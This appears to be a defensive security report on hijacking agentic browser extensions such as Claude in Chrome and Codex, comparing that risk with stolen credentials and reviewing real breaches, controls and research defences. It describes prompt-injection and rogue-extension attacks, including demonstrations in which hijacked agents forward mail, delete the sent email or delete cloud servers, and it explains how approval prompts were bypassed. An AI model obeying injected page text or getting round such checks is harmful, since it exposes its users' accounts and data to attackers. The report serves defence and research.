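An attacker could read Hanna's mail with a stolen password, session cookie or OAuth token, without hijacking her AI agent. Criminals have used these credentials for years. Hijacking the agent can give an attacker access to more accounts and leave fewer traces, but it is less reliable, and there is no public sign that attackers have done it yet.

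### Four prizes compared

| | Stolen password | Stolen session | Stolen connector token | Control of an agentic extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services it opens | One account, plus others that share the password or rely on that account for login | One site, or several sites run by the same company | One service, within the token's scopes | Every account open in that browser profile, and sometimes the user's connectors |
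| Second login factor | Usually required on a new device | Already passed, though some sites ask again before sensitive steps | Not required | Already passed, with the same exceptions |
| How long it lasts | Until the user changes the password | Until the session expires or someone ends it | Until the token expires or someone revokes it, which can take years if the app keeps renewing it | One task for planted text; until a fix or removal for a flaw or poisoned update |
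| What the service's logs show | A new login, often from an unfamiliar device | A familiar session, perhaps from an unfamiliar address | The name of the connected app | The user's own browser, device and address |
| Skill needed | Low | Low with ready-made malware | Higher, because the thief must usually break into the vendor or trick the user into approving an app | Low for crude planted text, high for finding a new flaw or taking over a publisher |

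Hanna's Google password would give an attacker access to her Gmail, her Drive and any site where she signs in with Google. If she has turned on a second factor, such as a code on her phone, Google will normally ask for it when someone logs in from a new device.

A session cookie avoids that check because Hanna has already passed it. Malware that steals cookies tends to take all of them, so a thief may get sessions for every site she uses, which would open about as many accounts as controlling Claude in Chrome. But the thief would usually use the cookies on another computer, which some services would notice. A company that accepts connections only from approved internet addresses would block the thief but not a hijacked extension on an office computer.

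A connector token gives narrower access. Someone with the token for Hanna's Gmail could read and send her mail, but couldn't open the supplier's portal. But the token works even when her computer is off.

A hijacker gains more from some products than from others. In the BragJack tests, the attack on Comet let an extension control the agent and also read local files, take screenshots and see the browsing history, according to The Hacker News. The attack on Claude in Chrome gave the researchers control of the agent but not those other abilities.

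An attacker's control of an agent may also be brief, since text in an email might steer it for only one task. But the attacker can use the agent to get longer-lasting access, as Koi did in its ShadowPrompt demonstration by obtaining a lasting token for a Google account.

An agent is also less reliable than a stolen cookie. The model may refuse, a classifier may block the step, or the agent may click the wrong button, and the attacker often can't see what went wrong. A thief who already has malware on Hanna's computer has little reason to use the agent instead.

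### Why a hijacked agent is hard to detect

Online services look for signs that someone other than the owner is using an account, such as an unfamiliar browser or a login from another country. These signs are missing when Claude works in Hanna's Chrome, because it uses her device, internet address and cookies.

With only behaviour left to go on, a service might detect that Hanna's account has opened hundreds of old messages in an hour, or written to a stranger at three in the morning. But legitimate use of agents produces similar patterns, because agents work quickly and can run on a schedule. A rule strict enough to catch a hijacker could also flag the agent's normal work.

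Working out who was responsible is even harder. Suppose Hanna's account emails a confidential drawing to a competitor. She may have sent it herself or asked Claude to send it, or Claude may have followed an instruction in a stranger's email. If the message went out through her Gmail tab, Gmail's records would look much the same in all three cases.

An investigator would need to know what Hanna asked for and what the agent read before it acted. The vendor may have only a partial record of this, and the attacker may have removed the planted text before the investigator looks for it. In LayerX's ClaudeBleed demonstration, Claude also deleted the email it had sent.

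A flaw like ClaudeBleed lets an attacker's command reach the model as the user's own request, so even a complete record of the conversation might show an instruction that Hanna appears to have typed. An employer could easily take that as evidence against her.

### How far one flaw or one update reaches

A phishing email has to fool each victim separately, but a flaw in an extension is present in every copy of the affected version. An attacker may need only one mistake by the extension's publisher to send out a malicious update, which Chrome then installs automatically. Claude in Chrome had about 21 million installations at the latest count, so a malicious update could reach a great many people within a day.

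A flaw usually lets an attacker reach fewer people than a poisoned update does, because the attacker still needs a way to exploit it. ShadowPrompt required the victim to visit a malicious website, and ClaudeBleed required another extension in the same browser. A poisoned update needs neither, because the harmful code arrives inside the trusted extension with all its permissions.

Each installation can also expose many accounts. If a million users each had ten accounts open, one update would expose ten million accounts.

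But when an attack reaches millions of users, someone is likely to notice it, and the vendor can replace one extension much faster than millions of people can change their passwords. If the attack depends on the vendor's own model, the vendor can also cut off access to that model. A spy who wanted to stay hidden might therefore do better to use a flaw against a few chosen people.

### No confirmed hijacking so far

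As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report confirming that criminals or spies have hijacked an agentic browser extension. The Hacker News describes the BragJack findings as "researcher demonstrations, not attacks seen in the wild". The attacks that Koi, LayerX, Manifold and Zenity reported were also their own demonstrations.

How much this absence proves depends on how often hijackings become public. If, for illustration, each hijacking independently had a 1% chance of being publicly reported, the chance that none of 100 would be reported is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. For 1,000 hijackings, it is less than 0.01%. Under that assumption, the absence of reports would be decent evidence against a large campaign but weak evidence against a few dozen targeted attacks.

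The chance of discovery is unknown and probably varies a lot with the attacker's aim. People notice when their money disappears, but they are much less likely to notice that someone has read their mail through their own browser.

Attackers may also have left agentic extensions alone because older methods still work and most people they could rob don't use one. Until December 2025, Claude in Chrome wasn't open to all of Anthropic's paying customers. As more people give these agents access to valuable accounts, the absence of attacks in 2026 will be weaker evidence about the risk.

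### Extensions that copied AI chats

Koi found that Urban VPN Proxy, a free extension that promises privacy, copied people's conversations with ten AI services, including Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. The publisher added this function in an automatic update on 9 July 2025 and switched it on by default. The copying continued when the VPN was disconnected, and users could stop it only by removing the extension.

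Koi found the same code in seven other listings from the publisher in the Chrome and Edge stores. The eight listings together had more than 8 million users. All but one carried a "Featured" badge, which signals to users that the store has reviewed the extension and that it meets the store's standards.

The publisher changed its own software, so this wasn't a hijacking. It had also disclosed some of what it did. A consent prompt mentioned AI chats but presented the monitoring as protection for the user. The privacy policy described sharing AI prompts "for marketing analytics purposes", but the developer declared in the Chrome listing that it didn't sell data to third parties outside approved uses. People who had installed the extension before July 2025 never saw the updated consent prompt. Koi's account includes no reply from the publisher.

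Chats can be valuable in themselves if an assistant has been summarising contracts and email. Urban VPN also ran its own code inside claude.ai, which is the access needed to exploit ClaudeBleed, a flaw in Claude in Chrome. Nothing suggests that Urban VPN's publisher tried to control Claude. But an attacker wouldn't necessarily have had to persuade people to install a new extension, because millions of browsers already had one that ran code inside claude.ai.

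### Poisoned updates from trusted publishers

The best-known takeover of a legitimate extension happened in December 2024. Attackers phished an employee of Cyberhaven, a data security company, and used the employee's access to the Chrome Web Store to publish a malicious version of Cyberhaven's extension. Cyberhaven confirmed the attack, and its *Final analysis* (2025) reports that an independent investigation by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton supported the company's initial technical findings.

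The employee had multi-factor authentication and Google's Advanced Protection turned on, according to Obsidian Security, which sells security for online business software. These didn't help because the employee approved a malicious app on a genuine Google consent screen. The attackers used that approval, an OAuth grant, to reach the extension, and then used the extension to collect sessions. RH-ISAC's *Cyberhaven Extension Compromise Part of Broader Campaign Affecting Multiple Chrome Extensions* (2025) reports that the malicious version sent cookies, session tokens and other sensitive data to the attackers.

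Cyberhaven was one of many targets. The UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) first counted at least 16 compromised extensions with over 600,000 users, and later raised this to at least 36 extensions with about 2.6 million users. These figures count the extensions' users rather than stolen accounts, and some users may never have received the malicious version or had anything the attackers wanted.

A similar attack a year later targeted the cryptocurrency that people keep in Trust Wallet's browser extension. In November 2025, an attack on widely used programming packages exposed secrets from Trust Wallet developers' GitHub accounts, including a key for uploading new versions of the extension to the Chrome Web Store. Trust Wallet normally requires internal approval before a release, but the key let the attackers publish a tampered version without it.

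Trust Wallet's Chrome extension had about a million users, and an early estimate put the losses at $7 million (Paganini, 2025, *Trust Wallet warns users to update Chrome extension after $7M security loss*). The thieves presumably took the money from a small fraction of those users. Trust Wallet released a new version and promised refunds.

Thieves were still using extensions this way in 2026. TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (2026) describes 19 malicious Chrome and Edge extensions that the security company Socket identified.

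In the Cyberhaven and Trust Wallet cases, the attackers took data they could use immediately without an AI agent. The same method would work just as well on an agentic extension if someone took over its publisher's store account or upload key. No such takeover of Anthropic's or OpenAI's extension is publicly known. After one, the attackers might not need the model, because they would also have the extension's permission to inspect and change pages.

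### The stolen token behind the Vercel break-in

The clearest recent case of attackers abusing an AI tool's access to other accounts involved a connector token. In April 2026, Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, disclosed that someone had broken into its internal systems. Vercel (2026) traced the break-in to Context.ai, a small AI company whose product a Vercel employee had used.

Context.ai offered a workspace where AI agents could make documents and act in users' other applications. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) says an intruder entered its cloud systems in March and probably took OAuth tokens belonging to some users. At least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's Google Workspace settings appear to have permitted. The intruder seems to have used one of the stolen tokens to get into Vercel's Workspace.

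According to Vercel, the attacker took over the employee's Google account, used it to reach the employee's Vercel account, and then got into internal systems. There the attacker decrypted some customers' environment variables, settings that a program reads when it runs. Vercel calls these variables "non-sensitive" because customers hadn't marked them as sensitive, but some could contain passwords or keys to other services. Vercel told customers to replace them.

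The two companies stress different failures. Vercel's account begins with the breach at Context.ai, while Context.ai points out that Vercel wasn't its customer and that Vercel's own settings allowed such broad access. These explanations can both be true, since narrower access would have made the token less useful, and the attacker wouldn't have had the token if Context.ai had kept it safe.

The theft also took time to discover. Context.ai detected the March intrusion, hired the security company CrowdStrike to investigate, and notified one customer it had identified as affected. It learned only in April, partly from information Vercel provided, that the tokens had probably been stolen too. Trend Micro traces the original breach to malware at Context.ai in about February.

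Even so, the token gave investigators something specific to look for. Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's Google app and urged other organisations to check for it, because the breach might have affected hundreds of the app's users. A hijacked agent working in Gmail through a user's own tab would have no equivalent identifier.

Such evidence can be unclear. When Vercel searched its own logs, it found a few more accounts that the attacker had compromised, but also some that showed signs of a separate compromise with no apparent link to the incident. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

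The Vercel breach wasn't a browser extension hijack, although Context.ai did have an extension. Securonix's *Vercel April 2026 security breach* (2026) reports that Google removed it from the Chrome Web Store on 27 March. Neither Vercel nor Context.ai mentions the extension in its statement, so the timing of the removal alone is poor evidence that it played a part.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

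Attackers also used a victim's own AI tool in the theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. The attackers had infected an engineer's computer through a fake job interview. On 20 October, they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems.

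Public accounts of the Binance hack give few details about how the AI tool helped, and none suggests that it was a browser extension. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that this was the first large publicly known incident to raise the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). He added that none of the other steps needed an AI model.

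The theft is therefore weak evidence about the security of agentic extensions, but it shows that capable attackers will use an AI tool if they find one with useful access. The attackers already controlled an employee's computer, so the tool seems to have helped them spread within the company rather than enter it.

### Instructions planted on the live web

Prompt injection is the only technique from the demonstrations that researchers have often found outside the laboratory, though they have found far more attempts than successes.

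In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that collects 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Google looked for typical phrases, had its Gemini model judge the intent of the suspicious text, and then had people check the results. Many of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection. The genuine injections included pranks, attempts to promote a business, and requests for AI systems to stay away.

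Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and these were crude. Some pages contained commands to delete the files of anyone using an AI assistant, but Google thought the commands were unlikely to work. The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers for that increase, so it could represent a small number of cases.

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March, is more alarmed in tone and says that attackers are actively weaponising the technique. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against it. The most common aim in Unit 42's data was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output (28.6%). Other aims included destroying data (14.2%) and getting past automated content moderation (9.5%). Some pages tried to make agents spend money, and one tried to make them send $5,000 to an attacker's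 account.

Unit 42 rates the severity of a case by what its author wanted to happen, so a page with a command to delete everything counts as critical even if the command has no chance of working. One of the more serious finds was a scam advert with hidden text meant to make an AI reviewer approve it, though Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this working against a reviewer in actual use. Both reports describe many attempts but no confirmed theft through a browser agent, so they differ mostly in emphasis.

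*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also supports the less alarming reading. It examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one affected page per 100,000 addresses. A few templates accounted for most of the cases, and many targeted crawlers, customer-support agents or hiring software.

The researchers then ran 5,200 experiments with 13 models and four ways of presenting a page. Smaller models followed the injected text in up to 8% of cases when they received the page as plain text. Formats that preserved the page's structure lowered that rate. About 70% of the injections were in parts of the code that the browser doesn't display, such as comments and metadata. An agent that works from screenshots or an accessibility tree would usually not receive those.

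These studies are a poor guide to the places where an agentic extension faces the most dangerous text. Google's archive leaves out most social media, and a scan of public pages can't reach the private inboxes and calendars that Zenity used in some of its demonstrations. An attacker with a working injection would also have good reason to send it to a few chosen people rather than post it on a public page where Google could find it.

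## Ways to limit the access and the damage

A hijacked agent can use only the accounts, sites and permissions available to it, so removing some of these limits the damage from almost any attack. Users can do part of this in their settings, and employers can do more. Preventing hijacking is mostly up to vendors and browser makers.

### What users can change

Anthropic recommends running Claude in Chrome in a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts, such as those for banking and healthcare. If Hanna created such a profile and signed in only to the supplier's portal there, an instruction hidden on a web page couldn't get Claude into her Gmail through a tab. Her Gmail connector would still work, because it belongs to her Claude account. The separate profile also removes much of the convenience, and each account Hanna adds to it brings back some of the risk.

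ChatGPT's built-in browser offers similar separation because it doesn't share Chrome's sessions. But users can sign in to websites there too, and ChatGPT can then work in those accounts.

Signing out of accounts also helps. Hanna's four services have 12 routes between them, and signing out of one leaves 3 × 2 = 6. But which account she signs out of matters more than the number of routes, because an attacker who reaches Gmail may not need another site.

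Anthropic also strongly advises against using the extension for legal documents, medical information, work accounts with sensitive company data, or sites that contain other people's personal information. Taken literally, this advice would rule out most office mailboxes, even though Anthropic built knowledge of Gmail into the extension.

Limiting a connector's access helps most when the service enforces the limit, as GitHub does with Hanna's two repositories. For Gmail, she could set the connector's sending tool to "Blocked" and send replies herself, but Claude might still be able to send mail through Gmail in a browser tab.

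Manual approval can stop both a planted instruction and a command from another extension if the user notices something wrong. Most people soon stop noticing, as Anthropic's experiment with professional testers showed, and researchers have bypassed approval prompts in several attacks. Manual approval makes most sense for short jobs that involve money or messages, where a few extra clicks add little work. Anthropic tells users to stop a task immediately if Claude opens unexpected sites, changes the subject or asks for sensitive information, but they can do this only while they are watching.

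Removing unused extensions reduces a different danger, that a publisher's mistake or dishonesty could put hostile code in Hanna's browser. If she keeps a coupon finder, she can block its access to claude.ai in Chrome's settings. It doesn't need to run there, and ClaudeBleed depended on an extension that ran on that site.

The same applies to old connector tokens. The token used in the Vercel break-in would have been useless if the employee had revoked it before the theft. Revoking a token takes a minute or two, and a person who needs the connection again has to go through a new consent screen.

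Users can also limit the information available to the agent. In OpenAI's Codex, turning off the Memories setting stops browser tasks from using saved memories, so a hijacked task has less private information to leak. The user then has to repeat preferences and background details.

### What organisations can enforce

Claude in Chrome is usually available to employees unless their employer turns it off. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls*, the extension is on by default for Team plans, and for Enterprise plans unless the company has previously disabled it. In organisations that have enabled Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, it stays off until an owner turns it on.

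Owners can turn the extension off for everyone. Enterprise organisations with custom roles can also limit it to certain roles. Owners can set an allowlist of sites, a blocklist or both, and the same lists cover the browser built into Claude's desktop app. If an employee types a blocked address into that browser, the page still loads, but Claude's tools don't work on it.

With an allowlist of three company tools, Claude couldn't open an attacker's website or an employee's bank account, but it could still read an attacker's message inside one of those tools. These lists control which web addresses Claude can visit and act on, so they presumably don't limit connectors. Someone also has to approve each new supplier's portal before Claude can use it. Anthropic recommends starting with a restrictive list and expanding it over time.

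Employees can also use their personal accounts at work. Anthropic supports a Chrome policy that restricts the extension to a particular Claude organisation, which would stop someone from using it with a personal subscription in a managed browser. The policy covers the extension, so it presumably wouldn't have stopped someone from using Dispatch with a personal account through Claude's desktop app.

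OpenAI gives administrators finer control over individual sites. Its *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* lists separate rules for visiting a site, uploading files, downloading files and using Chrome's debugging protocol. A company could therefore let Codex read a payroll site but not download files from it. Administrators can also limit approvals to one turn of a conversation and stop employees from saving "Always allow". Employees can't override these limits.

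The rules are easy to get wrong, however. OpenAI processes policies from top to bottom and skips everything below a matching policy marked "Stops after match", including the company's baseline. If an administrator marks an exception for the design team this way, and only the baseline bans the payroll site, the ban no longer applies to the designers.

Restrictions can also fail to reach a user's computer. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, as it stood in June 2026, Codex fetches a company's cloud-managed requirements when a user starts it and signs in. If the fetch fails and the computer has no valid saved copy, Codex continues without them, so employees can keep working during an outage but without the restrictions. Installing the requirements directly on company computers should avoid this problem.

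Administrators can also use Chrome's extension policy to block the extension from chosen sites, such as a donor database or a payment processor. Digital Matters recommends this for organisations that don't have OpenAI's Enterprise or Edu controls. Chrome enforces the block, so it should hold even if a flaw or a malicious update disables the vendor's own checks. Administrators should test the policy with the agent they use, because the debugger permission works without ordinary access to sites.

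The same management tools can limit which other extensions employees install. This is probably the best protection an employer has against commands from rogue extensions, although employees lose some tools they like. The limits cover only managed browsers, so a malicious extension on an employee's home computer could still have attacked a work laptop through Dispatch.

### OpenAI's site rules and Computer Use

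Digital Matters reports that, according to OpenAI, the browser site policies don't apply when ChatGPT controls a browser through Computer Use instead of the extension. Computer Use lets Codex operate desktop programs on macOS and Windows.

The description of the controls in OpenAI's administrator guide is consistent with this, though the guide doesn't state it outright. Site rules are part of Browser Use, which covers the built-in browser and the Chrome extension. The rules for Computer Use allow or block whole applications, and the guide mentions no site rules for Computer Use.

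Computer Use can also work in an ordinary browser. In June 2026, OpenAI advised people who wanted to keep browsing during a task to have Codex use a different browser. It also warned that websites may treat approved clicks and form submissions as the user's own.

If a company blocks its payroll site under Browser Use but allows Chrome as an application under Computer Use, Codex could probably still open the site by operating the Chrome window. Chrome's extension policy wouldn't help, because Codex wouldn't be using the extension. The company could prevent this by blocking every browser in the application rules or by turning Computer Use off. Blocking browsers this way has little downside if employees can use the extension for the same work.

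### What vendors can repair

Other extensions could command Claude because its extension trusted commands based on a web page's address. To authenticate the sender properly, a vendor can accept commands only from the extension's own panel, which other extensions can't alter. The vendor can also check that a person made the click that started a task, or stop accepting commands from websites.

These repairs make the tools somewhat less convenient. A button on claude.ai could no longer start a demonstration in the browser by itself. The loss is greater for a service like Dispatch, which was meant to let people assign tasks to their computer from elsewhere.

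Vendors can also make each approval valid for only one action and one use. If Hanna approves an email, the approval would cover only that text, recipient and account, and would expire once Claude sent the message. An attacker couldn't reuse it for a second email or change the recipient afterwards. The approval prompt has to appear where the attacker can't alter it, because the ThisBash attack got past Claude's questions by controlling the page that displayed them.

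The closest measured example is the service-side check in Hossen's test, which rejected every unauthorised request. Binding every click this way would bring back the dozen prompts of the invoice task, so it would be more practical to bind only actions such as sending, sharing, deleting and granting access.

A successful attack does less damage when the extension has fewer permissions. OpenAI's extension, for example, could request access to browsing history the first time a task needs it, rather than at installation, so people who never use that feature would never grant the permission. Vendors would find it harder to give up the debugger permission, which Claude uses to click and type.

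Vardanyan (2025), in *Building Browser Agents*, takes this idea further and argues for specialised agents with limits written in code. An invoice agent, for example, might be able to open only two sites and have no function for sending email. Vardanyan founded a company that makes a browser agent, and draws on a year of running it. The agent solved about 85% of the 53 challenges in WebGames, compared with 95.7% for people, which suggests that it works well, but WebGames tests browsing skill rather than security. Specialised agents would also give up the main attraction of Claude in Chrome and ChatGPT, that one agent can handle almost any site.

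Authenticating the sender does not stop prompt injection, because the sender is genuine. Suppose Hanna asks Claude to summarise her email, and one message contains a hidden instruction to forward the rest. The extension can verify that Hanna typed her request in its own panel and that the command to forward the messages came from Anthropic's model, as every legitimate command does. Both checks pass, although Hanna never wanted the messages forwarded.

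With a one-use approval, Hanna would at least see the forwarding step before it happened, but she would have to recognise it as wrong. Fewer permissions would leave the agent with less to misuse. Stopping the attack without relying on Hanna or the model requires software that restricts what a stranger's text can influence.

### Google's limits on Chrome's own agent

In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Google described one such restriction for Gemini in Chrome (Parker, December 2025). Each task gets two sets of sites, one that the agent may only read and one that it may both read and act on. In the invoice task, Gmail could be read-only while Drive allowed clicks and typing. If a message contained an instruction to post the invoice on another site, Chrome would block the post unless that site was in the second set.

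A separate component that isn't exposed to untrusted web content decides which sites are relevant. The agent can propose a new site during a task, but that component must approve it. Chrome also checks addresses that the model writes and allows only known, public ones, because an agent could otherwise leak private data in a web address.

Another model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action before it happens. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so text on a page can't reach it directly. This also gives it less information to judge by. If Hanna asked the agent to answer her email, the critic might mistake a reply to an attacker for part of that task.

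The agent also asks the user before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. It tries to pause before making purchases or sending messages. Parker gives no attack rate or figure for lost tasks, so readers can't tell how much protection the layers provide or how often they interfere with tasks.

The first version was also simpler than the full design because it tracked only the sites where the agent could act. That may explain why Gemini could read a frame from another site, as Roesner and Kohlbrenner found a few weeks later. In August 2026, Zenity demonstrated Gemini deleting servers from a cloud account, further evidence that the protections in use had gaps.

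Google built these limits for Chrome's own agent. Parker describes no equivalent for extensions, so Anthropic and OpenAI would have to build their own.

### Confining the agent more tightly

The most direct way to restore the separation between sites is to ask the user whenever data crosses from one to another, as a research design called SOPGuard does. It would interrupt Hanna's invoice task when the agent moved data from Gmail to Drive, even though she wanted that transfer. But it wouldn't stop an attacker who got the agent to copy her private account details into a public comment on the same site that held them.

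In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) track individual pieces of information. The website labels each part of a page to show whether the site's operator vouches for the content and who may see it. On a shop's page, the model would see the product's name but only placeholders for a customer's review and the user's saved card number.

The model can have a second, isolated model process a placeholder's contents. It can also read the review itself, but the software then treats all its later actions as possibly influenced by a stranger. The user must then approve clicks and form submissions on trusted sites. Private data can go only to sites that its label permits, unless the user approves another site.

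The researchers tested SPIDES with five models on 28 interlinked websites they had built. The test included 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which required moving data between sites, and 56 attacks. The researchers assumed that the attacker could choose the model's output whenever the model had read untrusted text. None of the attacks succeeded against SPIDES, while 53.2% to 73.2% succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the ordinary tasks.

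The zero result depends on correct labels. SPIDES treats unlabelled content on a trusted site as trustworthy and public, so attackers could exploit a shop's reviews if the shop forgot to label them. The user also has to list which sites to trust. Five of the seven authors list Microsoft as their affiliation, which could encourage adoption, but a great many websites would have to add labels to make the design useful for general browsing.

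*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that also hides strangers' text from the agent. An isolated model can read the text and answer questions about it, but only with a number, a date, yes or no, or a choice from a list. It could report that a product has four stars, but couldn't pass on a sentence telling the agent to visit another site. In the SPIDES test, 4.6% to 6.8% of attacks still succeeded against this design. The design doesn't control where private data goes, and even a false number can lead an agent to do the wrong thing.

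*Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) does not require websites to label anything. For every button or form field, Prismata gives a model the user's task and only the parts of the page that enclose that control. The model then decides whether the task needs the control. If someone asks the agent to order a bow tie, Prismata disables the button for changing the password.

Prismata also infers who wrote each part of the page, working from the outside in. Once it identifies a section as customer reviews, for example, it trusts nothing inside that section more than the section itself. It removes the reviews if the task doesn't need them, and otherwise lets the agent read them but not click on anything there. In a sample of more than 90,000 pieces of untrusted content from real pages, the method left about 0.1% without a clear safeguard.

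The main test used three kinds of deceptive pop-up on realistic websites. Prismata reduced attack success from an average of 85.5% to 0.7%. Without attacks, the agent completed 26.6% of its tasks with Prismata and 29.9% without it, a relative loss of about 11%. The agent failed most tasks in either case, so the loss could differ for today's stronger products. On 20 tasks, Prismata raised the estimated cost of running the models by 47%, from $1.11 to $1.62.

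Villa and colleagues tested only agents that work from text. Claude in Chrome also uses screenshots, and Prismata would need changes to remove hostile content from them. Prismata also isn't designed to stop an attack that stays within the task. For example, a fake review could still persuade an agent shopping for a bow tie to buy the wrong one.

**INTACT.** In *What It Is, Not What It Says*, Iqbal (2026) doubts that websites could label their pages reliably, because outside companies' scripts add and change content while a page loads. On 1,270 real pages, the browser's standard method failed to identify 58.7% of the elements that outside parties had created or changed. Iqbal notes that a single missed label raised the attack success rate against Nikolić and colleagues' design from 0% to 6%.

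Iqbal's system, INTACT, shows the model one element of the page at a time. When the model reads a note planted by an attacker, it can propose an action only on that note, and the software rejects a click on plain text. When the model reaches a "Pay" button, it no longer sees the note. INTACT also records which party's script created each element, and asks the user before acting on any element from an outside party.

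Iqbal tested INTACT on 1,091 real pages, using a model told to follow injected instructions. When the model planned from the whole page at once, the attacks succeeded on 73.1% of the pages. With INTACT, 12.8% of attacks got through the planning stage, and these could at most produce a request for the user's consent. INTACT wouldn't have asked for consent on 979 of the 1,091 ordinary tasks, which should help against approval fatigue.

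INTACT lost something the task needed in 3.7% of cases, according to an AI judge that compared the plans. Nobody carried the plans out, so the rate may differ in real use. INTACT also can't compare values in different parts of a page, which matters for tasks like finding the cheapest flight. The median planning time rose from 2.5 to 83 seconds. Iqbal estimates that running the model's decisions in parallel would cut this to 12.5 seconds.

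INTACT offers less protection in a mailbox than these results suggest, because it trusts whatever a site's own scripts deliver, and Gmail's scripts deliver messages from strangers. A hostile email still couldn't direct the model to press Gmail's send button, since the model would consider that button separately. But if the email contained a link, INTACT might click it without asking.

**Blocking requests.** *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) checks the requests that the browser sends to websites and blocks those that the task's policy doesn't allow. A request usually shows whether it will read a message or delete one, which is hard to tell from a click alone. The software works with existing agents. Zverev and colleagues point out that it doesn't track what influenced an allowed request. If Hanna's task includes sending email, planted text might still change what the agent sends.

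Websites could also publish their own rules for agents. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, propose a small file that lists which buttons an agent may press, how often, and when a person must confirm. A travel site could let agents check seats but require human approval for a booking. The file is easy to write, and agents would follow it voluntarily, much as search engines follow a site's rules for indexing.

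The proposal aims to coordinate well-behaved agents, so Marro and colleagues don't present it as a barrier to attackers. It could still help against prompt injection if the agent's software, rather than its model, enforced the rules about buttons, although an attacker's own website could permit everything.

The measured results come from different tests, apart from the three designs that Zverev and colleagues compared:

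| Design | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIDES | 28 purpose-built sites, 56 attacks | 0% | 67.1–86.1% completed |
| Untrusted Content Masking | The same | 4.6–6.8% | Fewer completed than SPIDES with every model |
| SOPGuard | The same | 53.2–73.2% | Needs approval when data crosses between sites |
| Prismata | Three pop-up attacks on realistic sites | 0.7%, down from 85.5% | 26.6% completed, down from 29.9% |
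| INTACT | 1,091 real pages | 12.8% led to a consent request at most, against 73.1% success without INTACT | 3.7% lost something they needed |
| Google's design for Chrome | No published figures | Unknown | Unknown |
| Permission manifests | No attack test | Unknown | Unknown |

None of these tests used Claude in Chrome or OpenAI's extension. Anthropic and OpenAI could adopt parts of the designs, but the results might differ with other models or when the agent reads pages as screenshots.

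### Which defences work against which attacks

A compromised update is the hardest attack to defend against, because it replaces the code that most of these defences depend on. Zverev and colleagues assume that the agent's software and the model's provider are trustworthy, and Iqbal assumes that the browser and the agent's software are. If an extension is compromised, limits enforced by Chrome or an online service can still protect the user, as can not having signed in to an account.

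| Defence | Instructions in page content | Commands from other extensions | Compromised update or vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate profile with few accounts | Limits the browser accounts within reach | Limits the browser accounts within reach | Limits the browser accounts within reach |
| Narrow connector access | Limits the connected data within reach | Limits the connected data within reach | Holds if the service enforces it |
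| Manual approval | Helps if the user spots the bad step | Helps unless the attacker can bypass or alter the prompt | No protection |
| Removing unused extensions and tokens | Removes some connected data from reach | Removes possible attackers | Ends future access through whatever the user removed |
| Vendor's site allowlist | Limits the sites, but an allowed site can carry an attack | Limits the sites the agent can use | Hostile code could ignore it |
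| Chrome's extension policy | Limits the sites the extension can use | Can also keep the attacking extension out | Still limits sites in the browser, but not connectors |
| Authenticating the sender | No protection | Repairs the flaw | No protection |
| One-use approvals | Help if the user spots the bad step | Prevent reuse of an earlier approval | No protection unless the online service checks them |
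| Fewer browser permissions | Limit what the agent can do | Limit what the agent can do | Limit the harm until an update gains more permissions |
| SPIDES, Prismata and INTACT | Strong protection in tests | Not designed for this | No protection |
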